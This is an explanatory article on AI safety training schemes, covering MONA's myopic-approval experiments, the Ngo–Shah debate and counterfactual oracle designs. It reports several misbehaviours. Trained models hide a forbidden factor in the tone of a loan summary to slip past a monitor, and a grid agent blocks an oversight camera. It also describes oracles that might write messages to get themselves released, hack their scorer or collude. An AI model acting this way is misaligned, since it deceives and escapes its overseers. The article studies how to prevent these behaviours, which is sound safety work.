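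With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance. The researchers ran each training method with five random seeds.

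The loan result is weaker evidence about monitoring than it might seem. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers suspect that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training, so the penalty probably didn't cause the model to hide it.

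The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, replaced the language model with an agent that pushes boxes into a hole on a simulated 4×4 board. The agent earns 1 point per box, minus 0.01 for each move, but its designers want it to deliver only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push one of the two boxes in front of the camera and then deliver both. To simulate an overseer with good judgement, the researchers computed the best strategy that delivers only one box and used its value function as the approval signal. With this signal and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box and stopped. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera.

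When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with heavy noise it performed well without cheating at some horizon. They also started one agent with a strategy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. This suggests that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

A longer horizon usually improves performance but increases gaming, though not always. The team gives a toy problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They don't guarantee that a short horizon rules out every multi-step scheme, because an agent can stumble into the first half of a long scheme when that half happens to look good by itself.

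The team built the settings for these demonstrations so that gaming would appear and they could see it. In another environment, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The models tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent, and the team left the result out of the main paper. Nobody has shown the method working on a long task with a language model. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, for which they think better monitoring is enough.

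### Why the rating must not use the result

A developer may want to improve the ratings by checking how things turned out. Farquhar and colleagues tested a mild form of this on the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model decide the loan from each summary, then rated the summary by the outcome. The rating did not depend on the later decision of the agent in training. But the agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable answer, and nationality again determined the decisions.

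A rating based on the outcome makes the learner take later steps into account, as a nonzero γ would. In the two-step example, Hugh could watch both steps, see that B led to a second step worth 0.9, and raise his rating of B. The learner would then pick B even with γ set to zero.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Where the rating comes from | What the agent can gain from |
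|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step | Only steps that she could build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Steps whose usefulness she can see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, does the forecasting | Tricks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report as tricks |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | Steps that nudge her into completing a trick without realising it |
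| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

They expect the overseer's prediction of usefulness to be the right reward signal in many cases, and they used it for the coding and loan tasks. With a prediction market instead, traders on the loan task might notice the coded tone, correctly forecast a high score and bid the summary up, and the overseer would then reward a trick she hadn't noticed.

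In practice, a developer would usually train a model to supply the ratings, and there is little evidence yet on how well MONA works in that case. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisited the grid experiment using the data DeepMind had released. In that data, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended thing in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended thing in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures confirm only what the original files contain.

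His new contribution was to replace the perfect overseer with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers, one to estimate the probability that an action belonged to the intended strategy and the other the probability that it belonged to the cheating one, and used the difference as the approval. His best agent never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. He trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The absence of cheating is therefore almost no evidence about the safety of learned approval. The experiment does show that the ratings have to be good as well as short-sighted.

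### Ngo and Shah on whether myopia matters

Five years before DeepMind's paper, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training has no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, who later became the paper's senior author, defended myopic training in a long exchange with him.

Ngo began with an equivalence. Write M(s, a) for the approval that the overseer gives to action a in situation s, and s′ for the situation that follows. For any approval function there is a reward function for which ordinary training would favour the same behaviour:

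R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

In the two-step example with γ equal to 1, the first reward becomes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for A and 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for B. The second rewards remain 0.5 and 0.9. The totals are then 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so a learner that adds up its rewards now picks A, as the myopic learner did, because the formula subtracts in advance whatever the next rating would have added.

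Shah accepted the mathematics but saw no reason to use it, because the overseer's ratings already identify which actions deserve credit. Converting them into rewards discards that information, and the learner then has to work it out again. Another participant noted that any behaviour, even random behaviour, is optimal for some reward function of this general kind, so the existence of such a function is no evidence of how dangerous a training method is.

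Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan optimal, because almost any simple reward becomes easier to collect with more power. He argued that a small error in approval is unlikely to do this, since the overseer would have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe. His example was the racing boat that spun in circles for points. A person rating its individual moves would never have approved of the circling.

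Ngo replied that this works when people already know what the agent should do. If the agent invents new strategies, the overseer must be able to tell which unfamiliar actions are good, and the natural way to do that is to predict and judge their results. She is then calculating a reward in her head, so the dangers of judging by outcomes return. If she expects power to help the agent collect more berries, she will approve of its gaining power. Shah thought she would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo thought that if she noticed this, she could penalise it just as well with an ordinary reward.

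He made the same argument about manipulation using the example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To rate the first paragraph properly, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the rest contains propaganda that would sway her, imagining it in enough detail may sway her too, and she would then reward the paragraph that leads up to it. If she can't predict the book in that much detail, he doubted that she could train an agent to build a rocket either, since that requires approving of particular nuts and bolts months before anyone needs them.

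Later research supports Ngo on one point. Shah had suggested that an overseer could watch a whole episode and then rate each action in it. Ngo objected that if a series of actions misled her about the final state, she would approve all of them in hindsight, which is the same result as ordinary training. The MONA paper excludes such ratings, and its loan experiment with the frozen copy shows a version of the failure Ngo described.

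Other results support Shah. Ngo's equivalence applies only if the designer constructs the special reward function, which she can't do until she has the approval ratings. Using the same ratings for both kinds of training, as the DeepMind team did, produces different agents. Ngo also granted that the methods differ when a learner can tamper with its own feedback, but thought this unimportant because a learner was unlikely to discover how by accident. The agent in Camera Dropbox did discover how by trial and error, though on a board with only sixteen squares.

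Both men agreed that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks myopically. By the end, they had traced their disagreement to their assumptions about the overseer. Shah expected the overseer, with help from other AI systems, to be more capable than the agent and therefore able to judge actions in ways other than guessing at their results. If the agent is more capable than the overseer, he didn't expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training.

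### Where to cut credit in a brain-like learner

The DeepMind team could treat each language model response as one step. To implement MONA, they split each recorded episode into one-step episodes and applied the usual training algorithm to each. Every word in a response shared only in the credit for that response.

A brain-like learner needs the same arrangement among its thoughts, because the thoughts that lead to a good proposal have to gain value from the rating. Suppose the learner thinks "these results look odd", then "compare them with last week's", then "propose running the test again", and an auditor gives the proposal 0.8. If γ were zero between all thoughts, only the last one would gain value, and the learner would never learn to look for odd results. So γ should be close to 1 within a step and exactly zero at its end:

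V(thought) ← V(thought) + α × (r + g × V(next thought) − V(thought))

where g is 1 inside the step and 0 at the boundary. Over many audits, all three thoughts approach a value of 0.8. If the next step opens with a thought worth 0.9 and g stays at 1 across the boundary, the proposal heads for 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 instead, and the learner again has a reason to care about what Hugh will think tomorrow.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes suggests essentially this, with temporal-difference updates that reach back only to the end of the previous step. In his brain theory, this means that when the learner makes a proposal, the steering subsystem would always override the learner's estimate with the auditor's rating, and nothing that happened later would be passed back to the proposal.

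The boundary between proposing an action and taking it is harder to find. Someone who goes upstairs for a sweater thinks and acts at the same time, and each stair changes what she sees next. A learner like this has no natural pause in which someone could rate a proposal. The designer would have to create one by keeping strong thoughts from reaching the learner's motors or network connection and letting out only finished proposals. This is easy to picture for an AI that writes emails and much harder for a robot that catches things.

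Blocking credit between steps in the update rule also does not separate the steps completely. In Byrnes's theory, value attaches to concepts, and a concept such as "the project is going well" can be active in many steps. A high rating on Tuesday raises the value of that concept, which then counts in favour of any plan on Wednesday that includes it. The learner may therefore come to like something beyond the next rating, even though no credit has passed between steps. Meanwhile, the world model keeps learning from everything that happens after a proposal is made, so the learner's knowledge of long-term consequences grows even though it earns no reward for them.

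Approval also requires many ratings. A learner that makes one decision a second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour day. If auditors check 1% of them, at five minutes each, the 288 audits take 24 hours, so one learner needs three full-time auditors. The designer could make the steps longer. With one proposal every ten minutes, one person could check all 48 of the day's proposals in four hours. But a longer step gives the learner more room to do something harmful or deceptive within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable damage. They admit that this limit may be tight for a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows how tight.

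Auditing a random sample of proposals keeps the training signal unbiased if the operators choose the sample only after the learner has made its proposals. The learner then can't limit its good behaviour to audited proposals, and each audited step has the same training effect as it would if auditors checked everything, but learning is slower. Sampling is a weak safeguard, however. If auditors check 1% of proposals, a single disastrous one has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

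The alternative is to train a model on the audits and let it rate every step. Christiano's approval-directed learner already works from predicted ratings, and a brain-like learner's value function would make similar predictions. But if the model's ratings are the reward, a learner that tries tens of thousands of steps a day will come across steps that the model overrates, and training will reinforce them.

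## How a counterfactual oracle is rewarded

A counterfactual oracle doesn't need someone like Hugh to rate its work, because a program can compare its forecast with what happened. Armstrong (2016) outlined an early version in *Three Oracle designs*, calling it the "Counterfactually Unread Agent". He later worked out the design in a paper with Xavier O'Rorke.

### An answer that opens the box

Armstrong and O'Rorke assume the worst about the oracle, that it may be extremely intelligent and cares only about its reward. It can only write answers for a user they call Alice, but it could write a message that gets her to release it, such as a promise, a threat or a piece of software that she would run. Once free, the oracle could collect far more reward than it would ever earn from honest answers.

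Suppose an oracle gets a reward of 1 for an accurate answer but could give itself 1,000 if released. An ordinary reward-maximiser will write a message meant to get it released even if the message has only a 1% chance of working, because 1% of 1,000 is 10, which is more than 1. Alice can't prevent this by asking only harmless questions, because the message doesn't have to relate to the question.

### One episode

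The design removes the payoff from such a message by controlling when the oracle earns anything. An episode runs as follows:

1. Alice asks about something that a machine will be able to check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle writes its answer, which goes into a sealed store.
3. A random device determines whether the erasure event E happens. Its probability, ε, might be 1 in 100.
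4. If E does not happen, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then does Alice see the answer.
5. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits until the profit is known, scores the answer against it and pays the reward, which ends the episode.

A message that persuades Alice in step 4 comes too late to earn the oracle anything, because its reward is already fixed at zero. In step 5 nobody reads the message, and the automatic system scores it as a very bad forecast. (Shutting down a learner that is supposed to go on learning is harder.)

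The oracle doesn't know in advance whether E will happen. Alice will probably read the answer, but what the oracle writes affects its reward only if she doesn't. So it does best to answer as if nobody will read it.

### Why the best answer is the honest one

Write o for the oracle's answer and F for the fact it is trying to predict. Let I_E be 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then:

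R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that pays most, on average, for reporting one's true expectation. The simplest is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². It belongs to a family of rules that all work:

S(F, o) = g(o) + g′(o) × (F − o) + h(F)

The function g can be any smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere, g′ is its slope, and h can be any function of the fact alone. Choosing g(x) = x² and h(F) = −F² gives the squared error.

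Since the oracle earns nothing when E doesn't happen, its expected reward is:

E[R] = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

The oracle can't change P(E), so it maximises the second factor. Let m stand for E[F | E], the value of F that the oracle expects if its answer stays hidden. Then:

E[S(F, o) | E] = g(o) + g′(o) × (m − o) + E[h(F) | E]

The first two terms give the height, at the point m, of the straight line that touches the curve g at the point o. A line that touches an upward-bending curve lies below the curve everywhere else. The height is therefore at most g(m), and it reaches g(m) only if o = m. The last term doesn't depend on the answer. So the best answer is:

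o = E[F | E]

This argument works only if m stays the same whatever the oracle writes. That holds when E happens, because nobody reads the answer. If Alice read the answer and acted on it, m would depend on o, and the oracle could raise its score by changing the world to fit its forecast.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram, like the one Farquhar and colleagues use for MONA. The diagram contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The oracle's reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first, the one people live in.

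### A company that responds to its forecast

Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrate the design with a neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changes the profit. For example, one company would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast. If people read it, the company earns 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, or 4.2 + 0.6 × forecast.

| Forecast | Profit if the forecast stays hidden | Profit if people read it | Error if people read it |
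|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle's best answer is 6, which is correct when the forecast stays hidden and 1.8 too low when Alice publishes it. More training won't remove that error, because published forecasts never count towards the reward. Under the same rule, any company whose forecast is published earns 30% more than forecast.

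The figure 10.5 is a *self-confirming prediction*, one that comes true if people read it. It solves the equation x = 4.2 + 0.6x. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would choose 10.5, because its error would be zero. Even a program that doesn't plan would approach 10.5 if it used the last published result as its next forecast. Starting from 6, it would forecast 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, and so on.

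Here the self-confirming forecast helps the company, but the oracle chooses it only because it is accurate. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, so a forecast of 10% would make itself accurate, and so would one of 90%. The two score equally well under squared error, so an oracle that maximises its score has no reason to prefer the one that makes the startup likely to succeed.

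### When accuracy pays for bad outcomes

The best-scoring forecast need not even be self-confirming. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's assumed formula for how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-confirming.

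Suppose we score the forecast by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. A forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected error of 0.09. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the formula makes the run 94.6% likely, and the expected error falls to 0.054. No other forecast does better, so an AI that maximises its score would tell readers that a run is certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming. The company above is an exception because the forecast determines its profit exactly.

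*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) traces the worry about such incentives in oracles back to Armstrong and O'Rorke and gives an example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is self-confirming, because a forecast above 70% brings extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, because the patient then gets no extra care and the forecast is only 20 points below the actual risk.

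A counterfactual oracle would do much better in this hospital, assuming that the staff give only ordinary care when they have no forecast. It would forecast a 90% risk, and the doctors would step in and cut the risk to 20%. The forecast would be 70 points off, but it would have served its purpose by prompting the doctors to act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to become self-negating prophecies.

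In other cases the reader wants to know what will actually happen. Heitzig objects that once someone has read the answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false, and the answer "describes the wrong world". In the company example, Alice can correct the oracle's answer from 6 to 7.8 only if she knows how people respond to forecasts, which is part of what she wanted the oracle to tell her.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range, set by a fixed rule that leaves the oracle no choice. Under a mild assumption about how people react to ranges, the range runs from the figure that holds when the oracle gives no answer to the self-confirming figure that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company, this would be 6 to 10.5. The range is honest, but an investor may find it too wide to be very useful.

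Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also drop the premise that nobody reads the answer. They train a predictor on a fixed body of data and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. The predictor can estimate what would happen if people read a given answer. If several answers would confirm themselves, separate code chooses between them by explicit, auditable rules. In the company example, the predictor would estimate a profit of 4.2 + 0.6x for each possible forecast x, and the code would publish 10.5. This forecast stays accurate once people read it, unlike Armstrong and O'Rorke's, but the method depends on someone writing good rules for choosing, which theirs doesn't need. The safety argument is also still theoretical, and parts of the system are unbuilt.

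### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the oracle can neither predict nor influence whether its answer is erased. If it could tell that Alice was going to read its answer, it would know that every answer would earn zero, so the reward would not favour a true answer over a message that gets the oracle released. If it could influence erasure, its incentive would depend on the scoring rule. Negative squared error is never above zero, so the oracle would prefer to have its answer read and receive zero. A rule that always gives positive scores would make it prefer erasure.

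*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasure events happen only in the "planning world", the model that the oracle uses to choose its answer. Alice would then always get an answer, but no real episode would test the oracle's model of a world in which nobody reads its answer.

The proof also assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the scorer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an online post that restates the design for machine learning, explains what this requires. The system keeps the oracle's answer in a protected store while another process, which can't access the answer, records the true outcome. A simple program then measures the distance between the two numbers. The post first claimed that an oracle couldn't game this set-up because the program does so little.

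Its author withdrew the claim after an objection from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher. The score comes from a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, and the oracle's answer may affect that machine. If the design relies on the machine being very hard to hack, it has the same weakness as locking a dangerous AI in a box. In the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, Turner suggested that the best-scoring strategy for an oracle that predicts stock prices might be to alter the tracking machine so that it always matched the answer. People couldn't notice this, because the design doesn't allow them to look.

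The reply was that the risk is still much smaller than when people read the answer before the score is fixed. That seems right, since a program that subtracts one number from another is easier to protect than a person's judgement. But the proof covers only a scorer that can't be manipulated at all, not one that is merely hard to manipulate.

The next assumption is that the reward is *episodic*, meaning that the oracle tries to do well only in the current episode. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, a reader proposed a strategy that would defeat the design if the reward weren't episodic. The oracle answers every question with the same release message, and Alice eventually reads it, however often the erasure event happens. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before Alice reads the message, so the message can't increase the oracle's reward for that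 episode.

The reader asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would cooperate. Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can make the reward episodic, and they can train the oracle episodically if it needs training. This determines what the oracle is rewarded for, but not what goals it will have after training.

Another reader pointed out that an oracle might expect other oracles, being similar, to have answered as it does. If it writes a release message, it has some evidence that an earlier oracle also wrote one, escaped and is about to free the rest. Writing the message doesn't cause any of this, but it makes the oracle's release seem more likely. The design therefore also needs an oracle that considers only the effects of its answer, not what the answer is evidence for.

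Finally, people have to follow the protocol. Armstrong's 2016 draft called its designs safe "given that humans stick with the protocols" and concluded that the early version of the counterfactual oracle would tolerate a slightly imperfect implementation.

### Why Alice must not ask again

Alice is most likely to break the rule about what she does after an erasure, when she still has no answer and may have another oracle available. If she asks that oracle the same question and reads its answer, the first oracle no longer earns its reward in a world where nobody has read a forecast.

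Suppose ε is 1% and Alice asks about the company. The system erases the first oracle's answer, so she asks a second, identical oracle, and she will give up if the system erases that answer too. The second oracle's best answer is 6. Alice has a 99% chance of reading it, which would raise the profit to 7.8. The first oracle can predict this, so its best answer is 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. If Alice is willing to ask a third oracle, the first one's best answer rises to about 8.9. The more oracles she is willing to ask, the closer this answer gets to 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that the design was supposed to rule out.

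In the worst-case model, asking again can do more than distort a forecast, because Alice reads the second oracle's answer before the first oracle's reward is decided. If the two oracles managed to cooperate, the second could write a message that got both of them released, and the first could then collect its reward.

Asking again is harmless in some cases. For example, if someone will succeed unless an oracle tells him that he will fail, both oracles predict success and he succeeds. But Alice can't tell in advance which kind of case she is in, and asking again gains her little. With ε at 1% and one repeat, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up without an answer. Setting ε to 1 in 10,000 and asking once gives her the same chance. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong recommends lowering ε for this reason. With a lower ε, the automatic system scores fewer answers.

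One reader suggested that the oracle could instead assume that people will ignore its current answer and all future ones. Armstrong thought this possible but unattractive. If Alice might ask n times, the oracle's answers would then describe a world in which the system erases all n of them, which happens with probability εⁿ. With ε at 1% and three attempts, the probability is one in a million. After that many erasures, Alice would be frustrated and behaving oddly, so the oracle would be predicting the consequences of that behaviour.

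Alice has the same difficulty if she asks different questions whose answers affect each other. Suppose she asks about ten competing companies, and each answer has its own 1% chance of erasure. When the system hides one forecast, the other nine are usually public and move the whole market. She should therefore submit all ten questions together with a single erasure event, so that the system hides all ten answers or none. The oracle's reward is then I_E times the sum of the ten scores, and each answer describes a market in which nobody has seen any of the forecasts.

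Alice can't apply this remedy to other people's oracles. A commenter on the online supervised learning post pointed out that several groups might each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market, each with its own random device. When one group's forecast is hidden, the others' are still public, so the oracles would learn from each other's effects and eventually make manipulative predictions. If two groups forecast the company's profit and investors responded to whichever forecast was public, both oracles would drift towards 10.5. To prevent this, the groups would have to use the same random event in the same way.

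### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke describe a second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can earn reward for answers that people read. It must choose from a short list that Alice has drawn up, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 20. A message that would get the oracle released is probably long and unusual, so such a list is unlikely to contain one.

In a later simulation, Armstrong compared four oracles that predict a number between −5 and 5. The outcome depends on the published prediction, and two predictions, −2 and 4, are self-confirming on average. He also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the error is exactly zero, to represent a rare answer that hacks the system or tricks the user. Each oracle made 10,000 predictions.

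| Oracle | How it chooses | Where it ends up | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | Averages all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 numbers, 0.1 apart, and keeps the best | 2.5, the hack | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Averages past outcomes from erased predictions only | 1 | 1 when hidden, all of it random noise |

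The first and last oracles use the same algorithm and differ only in the outcomes they learn from. The first treats the effects of its own predictions as facts about the world, and its error grows as it learns. The last, the counterfactual oracle, learns only from the 10% of turns in which an erasure replaces its prediction with 0, and it quickly settles on 1, the correct average for those turns. When its prediction is published, the outcome averages 2, so the forecast is wrong, as it is for the company.

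The low-bandwidth oracle avoids the hack only because 2.5 is not on its list. It still takes its own influence into account, and in about half the runs it settled on the self-confirming −2. If Alice let it choose between 6, 8, 10 and 12 for the company, it would answer 10, because publishing 10 leads to a profit of 10.2.

A short list of answers also limits how much Alice can learn, and combining several lists can remove the protection. Suppose she needs ten bits of information, enough to pick one answer out of 1,024. She might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, so that each has only 32 options. If she can check the first half by itself, she can reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. But if she can check the answer only when she has both halves, each oracle can supply half of a message that leads her to release them both.

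## Giving the oracle's reward to a learner that never stops learning

Unlike approval, the oracle's reward is easy to write as code. With squared error as the score, it takes two lines:

if E happened: reward = −(F − o)²

if E did not happen: reward = 0

A programmer can write this before the learner knows anything, because the fact F and the answer o are numbers and don't depend on the learner's concepts.

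Finding out F can take more work than writing the code. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) limits the questions to things that people can specify fully in advance. If Alice asks whether a medical treatment will work and the system erases the answer, someone still has to test the treatment to score the answer. A company's profit is easier to find out because the company reports it anyway.

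The larger problem is that the proof applies to an oracle that stops after each answer, while a brain-like learner carries on.

### Keeping one question apart from the next

In the original design, the system shuts the oracle down before Alice reads its answer, so nothing she does can reward it. A brain-like learner would still be running when she reads the answer. It could see her reaction, watch the share price move and take her next question. Its designers could separate its episodes again by resetting the learner or by limiting how far back a reward can reinforce earlier actions.

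To reset the learner, the designers would save a copy before each question. If Alice reads the answer, they would delete the version that wrote it and restore the saved copy. If E happens, they would keep the score's correction to the value function and discard everything else. This is close to the shutdown in the proof, but the learner would learn nothing from 99% of its episodes, not even the day's news. The designers could separately update its world model on recorded data, but that data would show how people had responded to its earlier forecasts.

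Cutting off credit after each answer is less drastic. The answer ends an episode, as in myopic training, so nothing that happens afterwards counts towards its reward. The learner keeps its memory and goes on learning about the world, so only the update rule separates the episodes.

The designers also have to decide what reward to give an answer that Alice reads. The formula gives it zero, and Michaël Trazzi argued in a critique of the design that all these zeros could prevent the oracle from learning anything. The arithmetic supports him, because with a learning rate α of 0.1, each zero removes a tenth of an answer's value. After 99 zeros in a row, about 0.003% of what the oracle learned from the last score is left.

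One reply to Trazzi asked why the system couldn't skip the update when someone reads the answer. He agreed that this would solve the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke also skipped such updates in their company experiment, where the network learned only from erased episodes. A brain-like learner could do this naturally. When Alice reads an answer, the steering subsystem would pass along the learner's own estimate, and nothing would correct it.

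### Scores that arrive late and seldom

Suppose Alice asks in January about a profit that the company will report in April. If each thought lasts 0.3 seconds, about 26 million thoughts separate the answer from its score, far too many for value to travel back one thought at a time. Byrnes's shortcut, in which the concepts active when a reward arrives gain value, would credit the wrong thoughts, because by April the learner is thinking about something else.

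The designers could pause the learner until the score arrives. Armstrong and O'Rourke start the next oracle only when the previous one has finished, which happens immediately unless the erasure event E occurs. With one question a day and an erasure rate of 1%, an erasure happens about once every 100 days of operation. If each score takes 90 days, the oracle is out of service nearly half the time.

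Alternatively, the system could store the question, the answer and the thoughts behind it, then replay them when the result is known. The learner could answer other questions in the meantime, but those answers might change the result. If Alice asks in February which companies to invest in, the learner's advice could push the profit towards its January forecast. The learner has a reason to do this if it still cares about its January answer, rather than only its current one.

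A long wait also gives others time to interfere. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* calls one such danger "reward takeover". The oracle might predict that a hostile AI or an unfriendly government will control its reward by the time its answer is scored. It would then have reason to write whatever that party would reward, and Alice would probably read it in January. Questions that resolve within days leave less time for this.

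The scores are also rare. At an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 answers produce about 100 scores. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network had to learn about each of 26 companies separately, so 100 scores would give it fewer than four per company. Armstrong advises lowering the rate so that Alice is less tempted to ask again, but this makes scores even rarer. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same 10,000 answers produce about one score.

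Trazzi worried that an untrained oracle might stumble on a message that gets it released. Others replied that the chance of writing such a message at random is infinitesimal and that nothing in training pushes the oracle towards one. This is convincing for a program that tries random characters, but a brain-like learner would compose even its early answers from ideas it already had. Another suggestion was to train the oracle first and use erasures only to keep it up to date, and Trazzi agreed that this should work.

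Christiano is more optimistic about the amount of data. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he estimates that a sophisticated learner with a few labelled examples would need about as much data as one with no labels. This suits a brain-like learner, whose world model learns without reward by predicting what it observes. The 100 scores would only have to teach it to write down what it expects, not how companies work. It could still draw a different lesson from so few scores.

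### The same design as supervised learning

Dai reads the design as *supervised learning*, which means training on examples whose right answers are known. The recorded outcome is the right answer, or label. The oracle keeps learning for as long as people use it, but only from randomly chosen episodes. An erasure means that the current episode has been chosen for training.

The learner gets more information from each erasure if it receives a label instead of a score. If it forecasts a profit of 6 and receives a score of −4, it can work out that it was off by 2, but not whether the profit was 4 or 8. A label of 8 would give it the actual profit.

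A brain-like learner's Thought Assessors already learn this way, and a designer could add one that predicts the recorded profit. That predictor, rather than the value function, would then determine the forecast. But it would base its prediction on whatever the learner was thinking, so something else would still have to motivate the learner to think about the company.

Developers usually label some data, train a system and then release it. The system can later fail because the world changes or because it relied on a pattern that existed only in the training data. To address this, Christiano proposes to keep labelling a random sample of the cases the system handles in use, and to choose the sample only after the system has acted, so that it can't behave differently on the cases that will be labelled. He would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random generator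 for this.

He had human overseers in mind, and his approval-directed learners work on the same principle. Unscored actions don't enter the labelled training data, and the learner acts as if each action will be scored. Audits and erasures therefore rely on the same mechanism, except that a person supplies the judgement in an audit and an automatic record supplies it after an erasure.

The guarantee is weaker for an oracle because publishing a forecast can change the outcome, while an auditor's rating of a proposal does not depend on whether anyone carries it out.

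The scores may also fail to determine what kind of predictor the learner becomes. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that many different policies would fit an oracle's historical training data equally well. Some would predict what will happen in the real world, and others what would happen in a counterfactual one. Erasures can separate these two kinds of policy only on questions where publishing the answer changes the outcome, so both get the same score on questions about the weather.

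*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) removed the reward, after Christiano asked whether the design needed one. The oracle predicts the next observation in a series. When the system hides a prediction, it adds a special marker to the record. The oracle always predicts what would follow if the marker came next, even when it doesn't. Comparing this prediction with an ordinary one also shows how much publishing a prediction could change the outcome.

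In a brain-like learner, this would mean taking the forecast directly from the world model, which learns from every episode, not just the erased ones. This would avoid sparse rewards, but someone would have to find the forecast among concepts the learner invented.

Dai thinks the supervised version may be unsafe even though it learns from labels. An oracle that keeps learning may perform badly, "possibly in a malign way", while it adjusts to a change in the world. If it can't predict people exactly, its approximation might behave like a person with inhuman values. He therefore thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke are wrong or misleading when they describe their designs as "both safe and useful".

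### Other rewards that keep arriving

The proof also requires the learner to earn nothing when Alice reads its answer, but a brain-like learner may have other rewards built in. These could come from a curiosity drive, which a designer might include to encourage exploration. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says such a drive makes the safety problems worse.

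Suppose a surprising forecast provokes an interesting reaction from Alice, and the curiosity drive gives the learner a reward of 0.1 for it. If the forecast is off by 2, the learner loses 4 points when the system erases the forecast, which happens 1% of the time, so the average loss is 0.04. The learner gets the 0.1 in the other 99% of cases, for an average gain of 0.099, so it does better with the inaccurate forecast.

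At these rates, the interesting reaction makes up for any error smaller than about 3.1. If the designers lower the erasure rate to 1 in 10,000, it makes up for errors of up to about 31.6. Rarer erasures give accuracy less influence because the learner receives the score less often, while rewards from everything else remain frequent.

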